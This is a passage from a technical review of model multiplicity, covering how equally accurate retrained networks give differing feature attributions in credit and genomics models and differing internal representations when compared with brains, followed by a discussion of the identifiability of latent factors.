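D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks and compared their predictions under changed conditions. Researchers who use networks for discovery also need to compare explanations across retrained networks. For example, a biologist might train a network to predict where a protein binds to DNA, then calculate an attribution for each DNA letter to find the pattern that the protein recognises. If a second network trained with a new random seed predicts equally well but its attributions highlight different letters, the pattern could be an accident of one training run.

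### Gradients and Shapley values

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes when a feature increases slightly. It describes the model's behavior only near the case being explained. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference case, such as one with average values, to the case being explained. It then multiplies that average by the feature's total change between the two cases.

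Shapley values come from game theory. The analyst gives the model the case's own values for some features and reference values for the rest, then checks how the prediction changes when one more feature takes its own value. The Shapley value is the average change over all groups of features that could already have their own values. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, write it as:

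φ_k = (1/M) · Σ [ f(S and k) − f(S) ] / C(M − 1, |S|)

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out feature k, and f(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have their own values. C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. With 23 features there are about four million groups, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample of them.

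These methods can disagree about a single model. Suppose a model multiplies two features, and a case has the values 3 and 2. The gradient is 2 for the first feature and 3 for the second, so the second looks more important. With a reference case of 0 and 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature 3, half of the prediction of 6. With a reference case of 0 and 2, they give the first feature 6 and the second 0. All of these attributions are correct, but the gradient measures how the prediction responds to a small change in each feature, while the other two methods divide up the change in the prediction from the chosen reference case.

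### Measures of agreement

To compare two networks, researchers also need a measure of how similar two attributions are. Brunet and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two explanations of the same case:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Explanation B | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

The most important feature is feature 3 in A and feature 2 in B. The top two features are the same in both, and so are their signs. The top three are also the same, but feature 1 raises the prediction in A and lowers it in B, so the explanations differ when signs are included. The rank correlation, which compares the order of all four features by size, is 0.8. Depending on the measure, a researcher could honestly report either close agreement or a contradiction.

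The choice matters even more for long inputs. Suppose two attributions of a DNA sequence with 1,000 letters put the same ten letters at the top but order the other 990 at random. Their top-ten overlap is 100%, but their rank correlation is about 0.03, because nearly all the ranks belong to letters that don't matter. Rank correlation can therefore be low even when two attributions agree completely on the only letters a biologist would look at.

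### Three causes of disagreement

Two attributions can differ because the models differ, because the calculation is noisy, or because the explanation is ambiguous even for one model. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Keep the same | Change | Cause of any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model and attribution method | Random samples used by the method | Noise in the calculation |
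| Model | Attribution method or reference case | Ambiguity of the explanation |
| Attribution method, reference case and random samples | Model | Difference between the models |

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) made all three comparisons in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular data sets (dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 larger networks on news articles. Networks trained on the same data set differed only in their starting weights. They kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy, which left 51 of the 100 for the radar data and nearly all of them for the other data sets.

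Explanations could vary widely even without retraining. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, gave very different answers when the group ran it repeatedly on the same network and the same tumour. The average distance between two explanations was more than 80,000 with 25 samples, the default in a widely used software library, and 0.2 with 125 samples. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others before their explanations settled. A researcher who retrained a network and used the default setting could easily mistake this sampling noise for a difference between the networks.

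After increasing the number of samples, Müller and colleagues compared pairs of networks on cases that both put in the same class. Measures based on the top features showed large differences for almost every data set and attribution method. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared gaps between scores, showed much smaller differences for gradient methods on the tabular data. One likely reason is that a very confident network's output hardly changes with its inputs, so all its gradients are close to zero. The distance between two such networks' scores is then small even if they rank the features in opposite orders.

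### The same predictions with different explanations

Brunet and colleagues studied people who apply for credit or insurance. They tried 408 combinations of model type and settings on each of three data sets, chose the best combination, and trained it 100 times with different seeds. They then calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the same reference cases and samples for every network. Two networks that made the same predictions for every possible input would therefore have had identical explanations, so noise and ambiguity could not have caused any differences between explanations.

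In a second comparison, they took the best 3% of all the models from their search, 36 for each data set. The table gives the probability that two models differ on a person's five most important features.

| | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed differs: top five differ in any feature or sign | 67% | 47% | 61% |
| Only the seed differs: a top-five feature reverses its sign | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
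| Best 3% of models: top five differ in any feature or sign | 90% | 70% | 89% |
| Best 3% of models: a top-five feature reverses its sign | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The first measure is strict, since two lists that share four of five features count as different. A reversed sign is more serious, because an applicant could learn that existing credit lines hurt the application when an equally good model would have counted them in the applicant's favour. Reversals were fairly rare when only the seed changed but common among the best 3% of models. However, those models had also learned from different random parts of the data, which may explain some of the increase.

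On two of the data sets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a person's predictions varied across models and how much their explanations varied. On Give Me Some Credit, the relationship was weak to moderate. The example with two features correlated at 0.99 shows how explanations can differ when predictions agree. When both features are 1, the models x1, x2 and 2·x1 − x2 all predict 1. With a reference case where both features are 0, the Shapley values for x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 1 in the second, and 2 and −1 in the third, where x2 lowers the prediction.

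Brunet and colleagues proved that correlation between features makes such reversals more likely in regularised linear regression, because it widens the range of coefficients among near-optimal models. With a tolerance of 0.02, the coefficient of x2 in this example ranges from about −1 to 1, compared with −0.14 to 0.14 if the two features were independent.

Neural networks can also differ in ways that hardly affect any prediction. Adding 0.01 · sin(100x) to a network's output changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it can change the gradient by as much as 1. Conflicting gradients therefore don't always mean that two networks have learned different mechanisms.

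### Networks that read DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Researchers train networks to predict binding, or related activity, from the DNA sequence and then calculate an attribution for each letter. These attributions often reveal known motifs and can help identify mutations linked to disease (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023, *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*).

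A network that reads DNA receives four numbers for each position, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one of these numbers, but no real DNA has a position that is 99% one letter and 1% another. This mismatch adds noise to gradient-based attributions, as Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*.

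The problem can make even networks with identical predictions look different. Suppose we add 5 × (S − 1) to a network's output, where S is the sum of the four numbers that encode one DNA position. S is always 1 for real DNA, so no prediction changes, but all four gradients at that position rise by 5. Subtracting the average of the four gradients removes this shift. Without such a correction, a comparison of two networks may detect differences that exist only for impossible sequences.

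Other differences between networks remain after the correction. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) trained 390 networks, with several starting points and regularisation methods, to recognise artificial 200-letter sequences that contained at least three of a set of planted motifs. They kept 327 networks that separated these sequences from the others almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.97.

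Since they knew where the motifs were, they could divide the average attribution at the motifs by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. This ratio varied widely among the accurate networks and was unrelated to their performance on test sequences, so choosing the most accurate network would not have given the clearest motifs.

With real DNA, nobody knows all the right positions, so Majdandzic and colleagues used a measure that doesn't need them. They took the 10% of positions with the highest attributions in each sequence and counted the six-letter words there. If a network relies on motifs, a few words should occur much more often at these positions than in the sequences as a whole. The measure adds up p · ln(p/q) over all the words, where p is a word's share at these positions and q is its share overall. A word with a share of 8% at these positions and 1% overall contributes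 0.17. On the artificial data, networks with higher totals generally had clearer attributions.

They then applied this measure, and a second one based on the attribution scores themselves, to 26 networks that predict how accessible DNA is in human cells. The most accurate networks were again not the most consistent. The more consistent ones seemed to show known motifs more clearly, but the group could judge this only by eye.

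Both measures compare many sequences within one network, so a high score doesn't mean a retrained network would find the same motifs. Majdandzic and colleagues also point out that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned more of them. A biologist who always chose the most consistent network could therefore miss the rarer motifs. A network that relied on a common background pattern instead of the true motif could also have consistent attributions.

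### Different methods on one genomic model

Some disagreement between attributions in genomics comes from the choice of attribution method rather than from retraining. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) shows attributions from three methods for one network with nearly perfect accuracy on simulated data, and the methods sometimes gave opposite signs at the true motifs. The paper shows only five sequences and proposes an alternative kind of network, so its examples illustrate the disagreement but don't establish how often it happens.

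In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ran a much larger test with more recent models. They applied five attribution methods to three genomic models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, that predicted the binding of five transcription factors. The average rank correlation between two methods was at most 0.37. A low correlation is partly expected when most positions don't matter, as in the example with 1,000 letters.

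The top 20 positions give a better comparison. The two methods that agreed most had an average overlap of 0.494, measured as the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on either list. Two lists of 20 with that overlap share about 13 positions, or two thirds of each list, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

Zhou and colleagues also checked the attributions against binding sites known from experiments. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, all five methods did reasonably well for CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif, but almost completely missed the known sites for SP1 and TBP. These two factors bind in regions with unusual proportions of certain letters, so the model may have learned to recognise the region instead of the motif. If so, no attribution method could find the motif, because the model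 wouldn't be using it. Hiding the highest-ranked positions hardly changed the model's predictions for SP1 and TBP, which fits this explanation.

A study that uses one method on one trained network can't detect any of these problems. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to review 3,575 papers that apply interpretable machine learning to genomics, and one of the researchers checked 100 of the model's results by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretation method and 2.8% tested an explanation with laboratory experiments. They didn't count training runs, so their review doesn't show how many papers checked whether their findings held after retraining.

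### Ten networks for predicting height

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained ten networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. Each network started with different weights and received the participants' data in a different order. For each variant, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its importance across the ten networks by its average importance. The median ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the attribution method. For a variant with an average importance of 1 and a ratio of 0.4, about a third of the runs would give a value below 0.6 or above 1.4.

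To test whether the importance values were correct, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the same data with 400 artificial variants added. Some variants had an effect that grew with each copy a person carried, some had their full effect with one copy (dominant), some had an effect only with two copies (recessive), and the rest had an effect only in combination with another variant. The table shows the share of each kind that ranked in the top 1% of all variants by importance.

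| Method | Each copy adds | Dominant | Recessive | In pairs | Median variation across ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard test of one variant at a time | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not applicable |

Smoothing averages the attributions over copies of the input with added noise. It made integrated gradients only slightly more stable across networks, but raised the share of dominant variants found from 39% to 99%. Every method missed at least three quarters of the recessive variants. Stability across retrained networks is therefore a poor indicator of how many real effects an attribution method finds.

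The test was probably easier than finding real causes, because real variants often have many near-copies. Reynolds and Pan generated each artificial variant from a person's height and random noise, so it had no near-copies except its partner in a pair.

### Averaging over many networks

Researchers can apply Breiman's remedy of averaging over good models to networks by explaining the average of several networks' predictions. Gradients and Shapley values for an averaged prediction are the averages of the individual networks' values, so chance differences between seeds should partly cancel out. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. For each of five financial data sets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights.

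The group formed 50 separate ensembles of each size and measured how often two of them produced the same top five features, with the same signs, for a given person. On the FICO credit data, single networks almost never agreed, and ensembles of 12 agreed about 40% of the time. On Give Me Some Credit, agreement rose from 50% for single networks to 95% as the ensembles grew to as many as 20 networks.

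Ley and colleagues also looked for ways to get more from each trained network. They added small random changes to a network's weights and averaged the resulting predictions. They also trained pairs of networks joined by a curve through the space of possible weights, along which the loss stays low, and took further networks from the curve. This table compares ensembles made from four trained networks, using smoothed gradients:

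| Data set | Number of features | Single network | Four networks averaged | Four networks with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |
| FICO | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |

Averaging increased agreement on every data set, but agreement remained low where there were many features to choose from. The two additions reduce the number of networks to train, although the final ensemble still runs many networks for each prediction. Ensembles were generally at least as accurate as single networks.

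The number of networks a study needs depends on how close the features are in importance. Suppose two variants have average importances of 1 and 0.8, and each varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4, similar to the variation in the height networks. If the variation is normally distributed and independent, one network ranks them in the wrong order 36% of the time. An average over 10 networks does so 13% of the time, and an average over 30 about 3%. Three or five runs can identify a feature that is much more important than the rest, but they can't reliably rank features of similar importance.

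Averaging over more runs only describes more precisely the networks that one training procedure produces. Suppose 70% of runs use one of two near-copies and 30% use the other. Large ensembles will then consistently give the first copy more than twice the importance of the second, even if the second is the real cause. Choosing the starting weights in another way could reverse the split. Ley and colleagues used a single set of training settings for each data set, and Brunet and colleagues found much more disagreement when the settings varied too. Two laboratories using different settings could therefore each get consistent results from their own ensembles but disagree with each other.

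Greater agreement between explanations can even be a bad sign. When Ley and colleagues added more noise to the weights, explanations sometimes kept becoming more alike after accuracy had started to fall. They avoided this by capping the accuracy loss at one percentage point, but a researcher who looked only at agreement might choose a model that had lost real information.

An average can also hide disagreement between networks. If a feature has an attribution of 0.5 in half of the networks and −0.5 in the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a feature that no network uses. Researchers therefore need to report the spread as well as the average. Ley and colleagues mention an earlier remedy, selective ensembles, which abstain when the prediction is too uncertain. Abstaining wouldn't catch every unstable explanation, because networks can agree on a prediction even when their attributions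 differ.

As with the cancer genes, biologists need an experiment to find out whether a motif matters in a cell. Nagai and colleagues describe reporter assays, which measure the activity of thousands of altered sequences at once, and CRISPR experiments, which can suppress longer stretches of DNA in their natural place. Researchers can also have the network predict the effect of the same changes, but this tests only what the network has learned and may fail if the altered sequence is unlike its training data. Dense laboratory tests are still practical for only a few places in the genome, so an ensemble can help choose which motifs to test first.

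## Comparing the representations of identically trained networks, and of networks and brains

Equally accurate networks can also differ in their representations, the patterns of activity that an input produces inside them. This matters most to neuroscientists, who use trained networks as models of the brain. They show the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey, record both responses, and treat a close match as evidence that the network is a good model. That evidence is much weaker if retraining the network would change its representations, or if very different networks match the brain equally well.

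### Three measures of similarity

Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the fifth unit in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Common measures of similarity avoid this problem in different ways, and each ignores certain differences between the networks.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between stimuli. The researcher calculates the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli and stores these distances in a matrix. Two systems are similar if their matrices are correlated. Here is an example with three pictures and three networks of two units each:

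| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity for cat | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Activity for dog | (0, 3) | (0.2, 2.4) | (0, 3) |
| Activity for car | (4, 0) | (5.2, 2.4) | (1, 0) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from cat to car | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Distance from dog to car | 5 | 5 | 3.16 |

In network A, one unit responds only to the car and the other only to the dog. In network B, one unit responds equally to both. The units look quite different, but B's activity is A's after a rotation and a shift, so the distances in the two networks are identical and their correlation is 1. Network C is A with the first unit's activity divided by four, and its distances have a correlation of only 0.07 with A's.

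Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activity matrices X and Y, which have one row per stimulus and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotations and changes of overall scale do not affect CKA, but stretching a single unit does. CKA is 1 for A and B and 0.72 for A and C.

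The third method, linear regression, predicts each recorded neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's units. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new stimuli. Because the weights can undo any stretching, A predicts both B and C perfectly. A and C are therefore almost unrelated, fairly similar and equivalent by the three measures, respectively.

### Ten copies of the same network

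Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small image network, All-CNN-C, that differed only in their starting weights. The copies classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the copies' responses to 1,000 images, measuring the distance between the responses to each pair of images, or 499,500 distances per layer. The first layers were very similar, but in the last layer two copies shared on average only 44% of the variance in their distances. A second design, All-CNN-7, reached 71%. In AlexNet, a larger network that neuroscientists have often compared with brains, the lowest figure for any layer was 62%. Changing the starting weights had about as much effect as training on completely different images of the same categories.

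Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so 44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.67. The figure also depends on how the researcher measures distance. The main analysis used correlation distance, which is small when two patterns rise and fall across the same units. A rotation can change this distance. With Euclidean distance, the measure used in the three-picture example, the copies of All-CNN-C shared 74% of their variance.

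Most of the disagreement was within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average activity for each of the ten categories, the shared variance rose from 44% to 88%. The distance between cats and trucks was therefore similar across copies, but the distance between one cat and another varied much more. This is because the training task rewards a network for separating the categories but hardly constrains how it arranges the pictures inside each one. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the shared variance in the original comparison from 44% to at most 65%.

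Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and studying a group of them. A good match between a single network and a brain could be partly luck. Their experiment didn't include brain recordings, so it doesn't show how much a network's match to a brain would change with the random seed. The risk of a lucky match is probably smaller for early visual areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that AlexNet's third layer best predicted V4, an intermediate visual area, and in that layer Mehrer's copies shared more than 95% of the variance.

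### Can a brain score identify the right network?

Networks with very different designs also predict brain activity about equally well. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys. The networks included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and transformers, which use attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. In three of the four visual areas, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks designed to imitate its known properties did clearly better.

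*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* similarly compares nine networks with human brain scans. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2024) report that even large language models, which are not built for vision, accurately predict visual brain activity in humans and macaques. However, when Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, none fully captured the higher-level representations of real objects.

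The near-ties could mean that the networks are equally good models of the brain, or that the scores can't distinguish between them. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 units per layer and tried to identify the design by comparing the network with six candidates. One candidate had the same design, but nearly always a different seed. These conditions were much better than in a real study, where the recordings are noisy and typically come from a few hundred sites, and the right model may not be among the candidates.

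Regression identified the right design for most layers but the wrong one for several. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, the best match was CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist with only this result might have concluded that the system needs feedback. CKA always identified the right design, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when the researchers recorded every unit.

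No candidate network will match the brain in every detail, so scientists usually want to identify a general principle, such as convolution or attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, none of them identical to the target. Scores varied so much within each type that the averages of the two types did not differ significantly for many layers. For one convolutional target, ResNet34, the difference was not significant in seven layers with CKA and six with regression. A real difference could go undetected with only 26 networks, but a study that compared one network of each type could easily get the wrong answer.

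The choice of images also affects the result. Comparisons using photographs and realistic images of objects identified the target better than those using textures and noise, although the texture set had only 135 images and the others had at least 3,000. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) analysed the recordings behind one part of Brain-Score and found that much of the predictive score came from the backgrounds of the images, not the objects. Schaeffer et al. (2024), in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, argue more generally that a network may score highly because its representations suit linear regression, whether or not they resemble the brain's.

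### Do networks that learn to navigate develop grid cells?

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each fires when the animal reaches any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice covering the floor. Grid cells with the same lattice spacing form a module, and the spacing increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

Several groups have trained networks on path integration, which is tracking position from one's own movements, and found units with grid-like activity. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) was an early example. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical theory of why the patterns appear. If path integration reliably produces grid cells, that could explain why brains have them.

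Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how reliably trained networks develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs, settings and seeds to report their position in a virtual arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to do this with an error below 10 centimetres, but few developed grid cells, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the threshold for a grid cell.

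Whether grid cells appeared depended on the output the networks had to produce. They didn't appear when the networks reported coordinates, or when the outputs imitated place cells (which fire at particular locations) with a simple bump of activity around each location. They appeared only when each bump also had a ring of inhibition with a particular shape around it.

Pattern-formation theory explains why the ring matters. Suppose each unit excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away. The strength with which the connections amplify a wave of spatial frequency k is:

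G(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² k²/2)

Here α_E and α_I are the strengths of excitation and inhibition, and σ_E and σ_I are their widths. Without inhibition, G is highest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity. Wider inhibition can move the peak to a positive k, and if the peak is high enough, a pattern with period 2π/k develops. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres and excitation twice as strong as inhibition, the period is 78 centimetres, and doubling both widths doubles the period. In the trained networks, correlations between the required outputs act like these connections, so the choice of output can determine whether a lattice forms and its spacing.

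In the networks that did develop grid cells, the lattice spacing followed the width of the artificial place cells' bumps, which the programmer sets, and nearly all of these networks had only one module. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the artificial place cells more realistic, with several bumps of different sizes per cell, the networks still tracked their position but no longer developed grid cells. The published descriptions of some earlier models also differed from their code, and networks trained with the output described in the papers didn't form grids.

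Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells robustly appear when the earlier theory predicts them, and only then. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* develops the theory further, emphasising that the networks must have nonnegative firing rates, and reports that the trained models fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed ones. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their objection in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), arguing that researchers insert the grid pattern through choices unrelated to path integration. Schaeffer's group had been unable to reproduce key findings of the 2019 paper. According to FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*, they later rewrote the code released by Sorscher's group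 to test it further.

Both sides agree that the required output matters, but they disagree about how reliably grids appear when the theory allows them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 1,086 networks with outputs in the range where they understood the theory to predict grids, and only one did as well as networks with the most favourable output. Two more runs with that network's settings but different seeds failed. These results conflict with the reply's claim that grids emerge robustly, unless the theory's conditions are narrower than Schaeffer and colleagues assumed.

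The evidence that path integration alone doesn't lead to grid cells is strong, because thousands of networks learned the task without developing them. The share of networks that developed grid cells is less informative, since it depends on which settings the researchers tried, just as D'Amour's epidemic forecasts depended on the starting values. The experiments don't show whether path integration combined with other requirements produces grid cells in animals. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that those requirements may include error correction and the ability to represent a very large range of positions.

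A network can also match brain recordings without sharing the brain area's best-known features. An earlier study found that networks trained this way explained the activity of a mouse's entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet such networks have few grid cells and usually only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the regression can fit the recordings better when a network's activity varies in more independent ways. They found this pattern among five network designs but call the evidence preliminary.

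### Dimensions that most networks share

Some parts of a representation recur in nearly every network. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) divided each layer's activity into principal components, which are uncorrelated dimensions ordered by how much of the variation they account for. For each dimension, they measured how well other networks could predict it (universality) and how well brain scans of eight people could predict it (brain similarity). The table shows the rank correlation between these two measures.

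| What differs between the networks | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation after adjusting for component order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Design | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions were specific to one network and unrelated to the brain scans. But a small number appeared in nearly all the networks, and these were by far the most similar to the brain. The untrained networks also shared some dimensions because they had processed the same photographs, but these were much less similar to the brain, so the similarity depends partly on training. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its measured similarity to the brain. This could explain the near-ties on Brain-Score, since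 we can't learn much about networks' designs from a score that depends mainly on dimensions they all share.

These results are compatible with the differences that Mehrer and colleagues found. Suppose two networks each have 100 dimensions. Five are shared and have a variance of 10 each, and the other 95 are unrelated and have a variance of 0.1 each. With enough stimuli, the CKA between the networks is 500 / 500.95, or 0.998, even though 95% of their dimensions have nothing in common. A researcher could correctly report either that the representations are almost identical or that they are mostly different.

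Real networks seem to partly fit this description, because much of the relationship in the table disappears after adjusting for the order of the components. Mehrer's copies differed more than the example suggests, but RSA doesn't allow the reweighting that Chen and Bonner's regression does. Chen and Bonner also discarded information about where features occurred in the image.

Dimensions with little variance can be important. *Representation Biases* describes how networks represent some features more strongly than others, for example because those features are simpler or more common in the data. Linear features tend to dominate the representations of large language models, although the models also weakly represent many nonlinear ones. A comparison based on the strongest dimensions could therefore miss a difference in what two networks compute. But some dimensions specific to one network may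 be left over from its random starting weights and have no function.

### Do representations converge as models improve?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world, even when the models differ in design or when some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence came mainly from measuring whether the stimuli closest to a given stimulus in one model are also closest to it in another. If the hypothesis is right, multiplicity in representations should shrink as models improve.

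Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. For example, two networks whose units have independent random activities have nothing in common, but if each has p units, their CKA over n stimuli is about p/(n + p). With 1,000 pictures, CKA is about 0.09 for networks of 100 units and 0.91 for networks of 10,000.

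To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores they got after randomly re-pairing the stimuli between the two networks. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA then disappeared. Agreement about which stimuli are neighbours remained, including between image and text models, but agreement about the distances between neighbours did not. For example, two models can both place a cat closer to a dog than to a car, while the car is twice as far away as the dog in one model and 50 times as far in the other.

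This correction is disputed. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating this maximum can remove the growth in CKA with model size, so they consider global convergence an open question. They also point out that Huh's hypothesis claims much stronger agreement than shared neighbours can establish. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some use the identity of neighbours and others use distances. So the contrast Gröger and colleagues found doesn't by itself show that models agree locally and disagree globally.

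*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains. If brains share the common representation, then whatever makes models converge, such as larger size, should also make them more similar to brains. Such a trend would support the hypothesis only weakly, because larger models may also give a regression more dimensions to use. Models with shared neighbours may also still use different features. In the earlier credit example, two models could treat the same borrowers as similar, one because of their risk scores and the other because of their revolving credit.

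### From similar responses to a shared mechanism

All these measures compare responses, and different mechanisms can produce the same responses. Han and colleagues cite a study in which a computer-graphics model best predicted how monkey neurons respond to faces. The model relies on steps, such as lining up matching points on different faces, that have no obvious counterpart in neurons. Han and colleagues also cite simulations in which many settings of a small neural circuit produced the same rhythm of activity.

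Conversely, a mechanism that improves a network's performance on a task may not be necessary for the task. Earlier work had suggested that a visual reasoning task required feedback, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that it might not.

Researchers can learn more by changing one factor at a time. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained a family of image models, systematically varying the model, the amount of training or the data, and compared their representations with the brain's. This can show which factor makes a model's responses more like the brain's, but not that the brain depends on the same factor.

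Han and colleagues recommend testing a mechanism with anatomical experiments and stimuli for which the candidate models make different predictions. For example, a network with only local connections combines nearby parts of an image first, while a densely connected one can combine distant parts immediately. A neuroscientist could change one part of a picture and check whether the response to a distant part changes too. This could rule out one of the two designs even if both predict responses to ordinary photographs equally well.

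## Identifiability proofs and claims of discovered latent factors

Some researchers hope that a model's internal quantities will reveal something nobody has measured. They fit a latent-variable model, which assumes that a few unmeasured numbers, the latent factors, produce each observation through a function called the decoder. For example, the activity of thousands of genes in a cell might depend mainly on how fast the cell is dividing and how stressed it is. If a model finds two factors in the gene measurements, a biologist may want to interpret them as division and stress.

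That interpretation is safe only if the factors are identifiable, which means that unlimited data would determine them uniquely or up to a harmless change, such as their order. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give 69% heads, so no number of tosses can distinguish between them.

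### Rotating two factors

Suppose that division (z1) and stress (z2) are independent and that each has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. We can replace them with two new factors by rotating them through any angle θ:

w1 = z1 · cos θ + z2 · sin θ

w2 = −z1 · sin θ + z2 · cos θ

Each new factor has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so w1 and w2 have the same distribution as z1 and z2. A decoder that rotates the new factors back and then applies the original decoder produces the same data.

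At a rotation of 45 degrees, w1 is 0.71 · (z1 + z2) and w2 is 0.71 · (z2 − z1), so each "discovered" factor is an equal mixture of division and stress. A fast-dividing, unstressed cell at z = (2, 0) and a stressed cell at z = (0, 2) both have a w1 of 1.41, so a biologist who sorted cells by the first factor would group them together. A drug that reduced only stress would change both factors. Every angle gives the same loss, so the Rashomon set contains infinitely many models even when the tolerance is zero.

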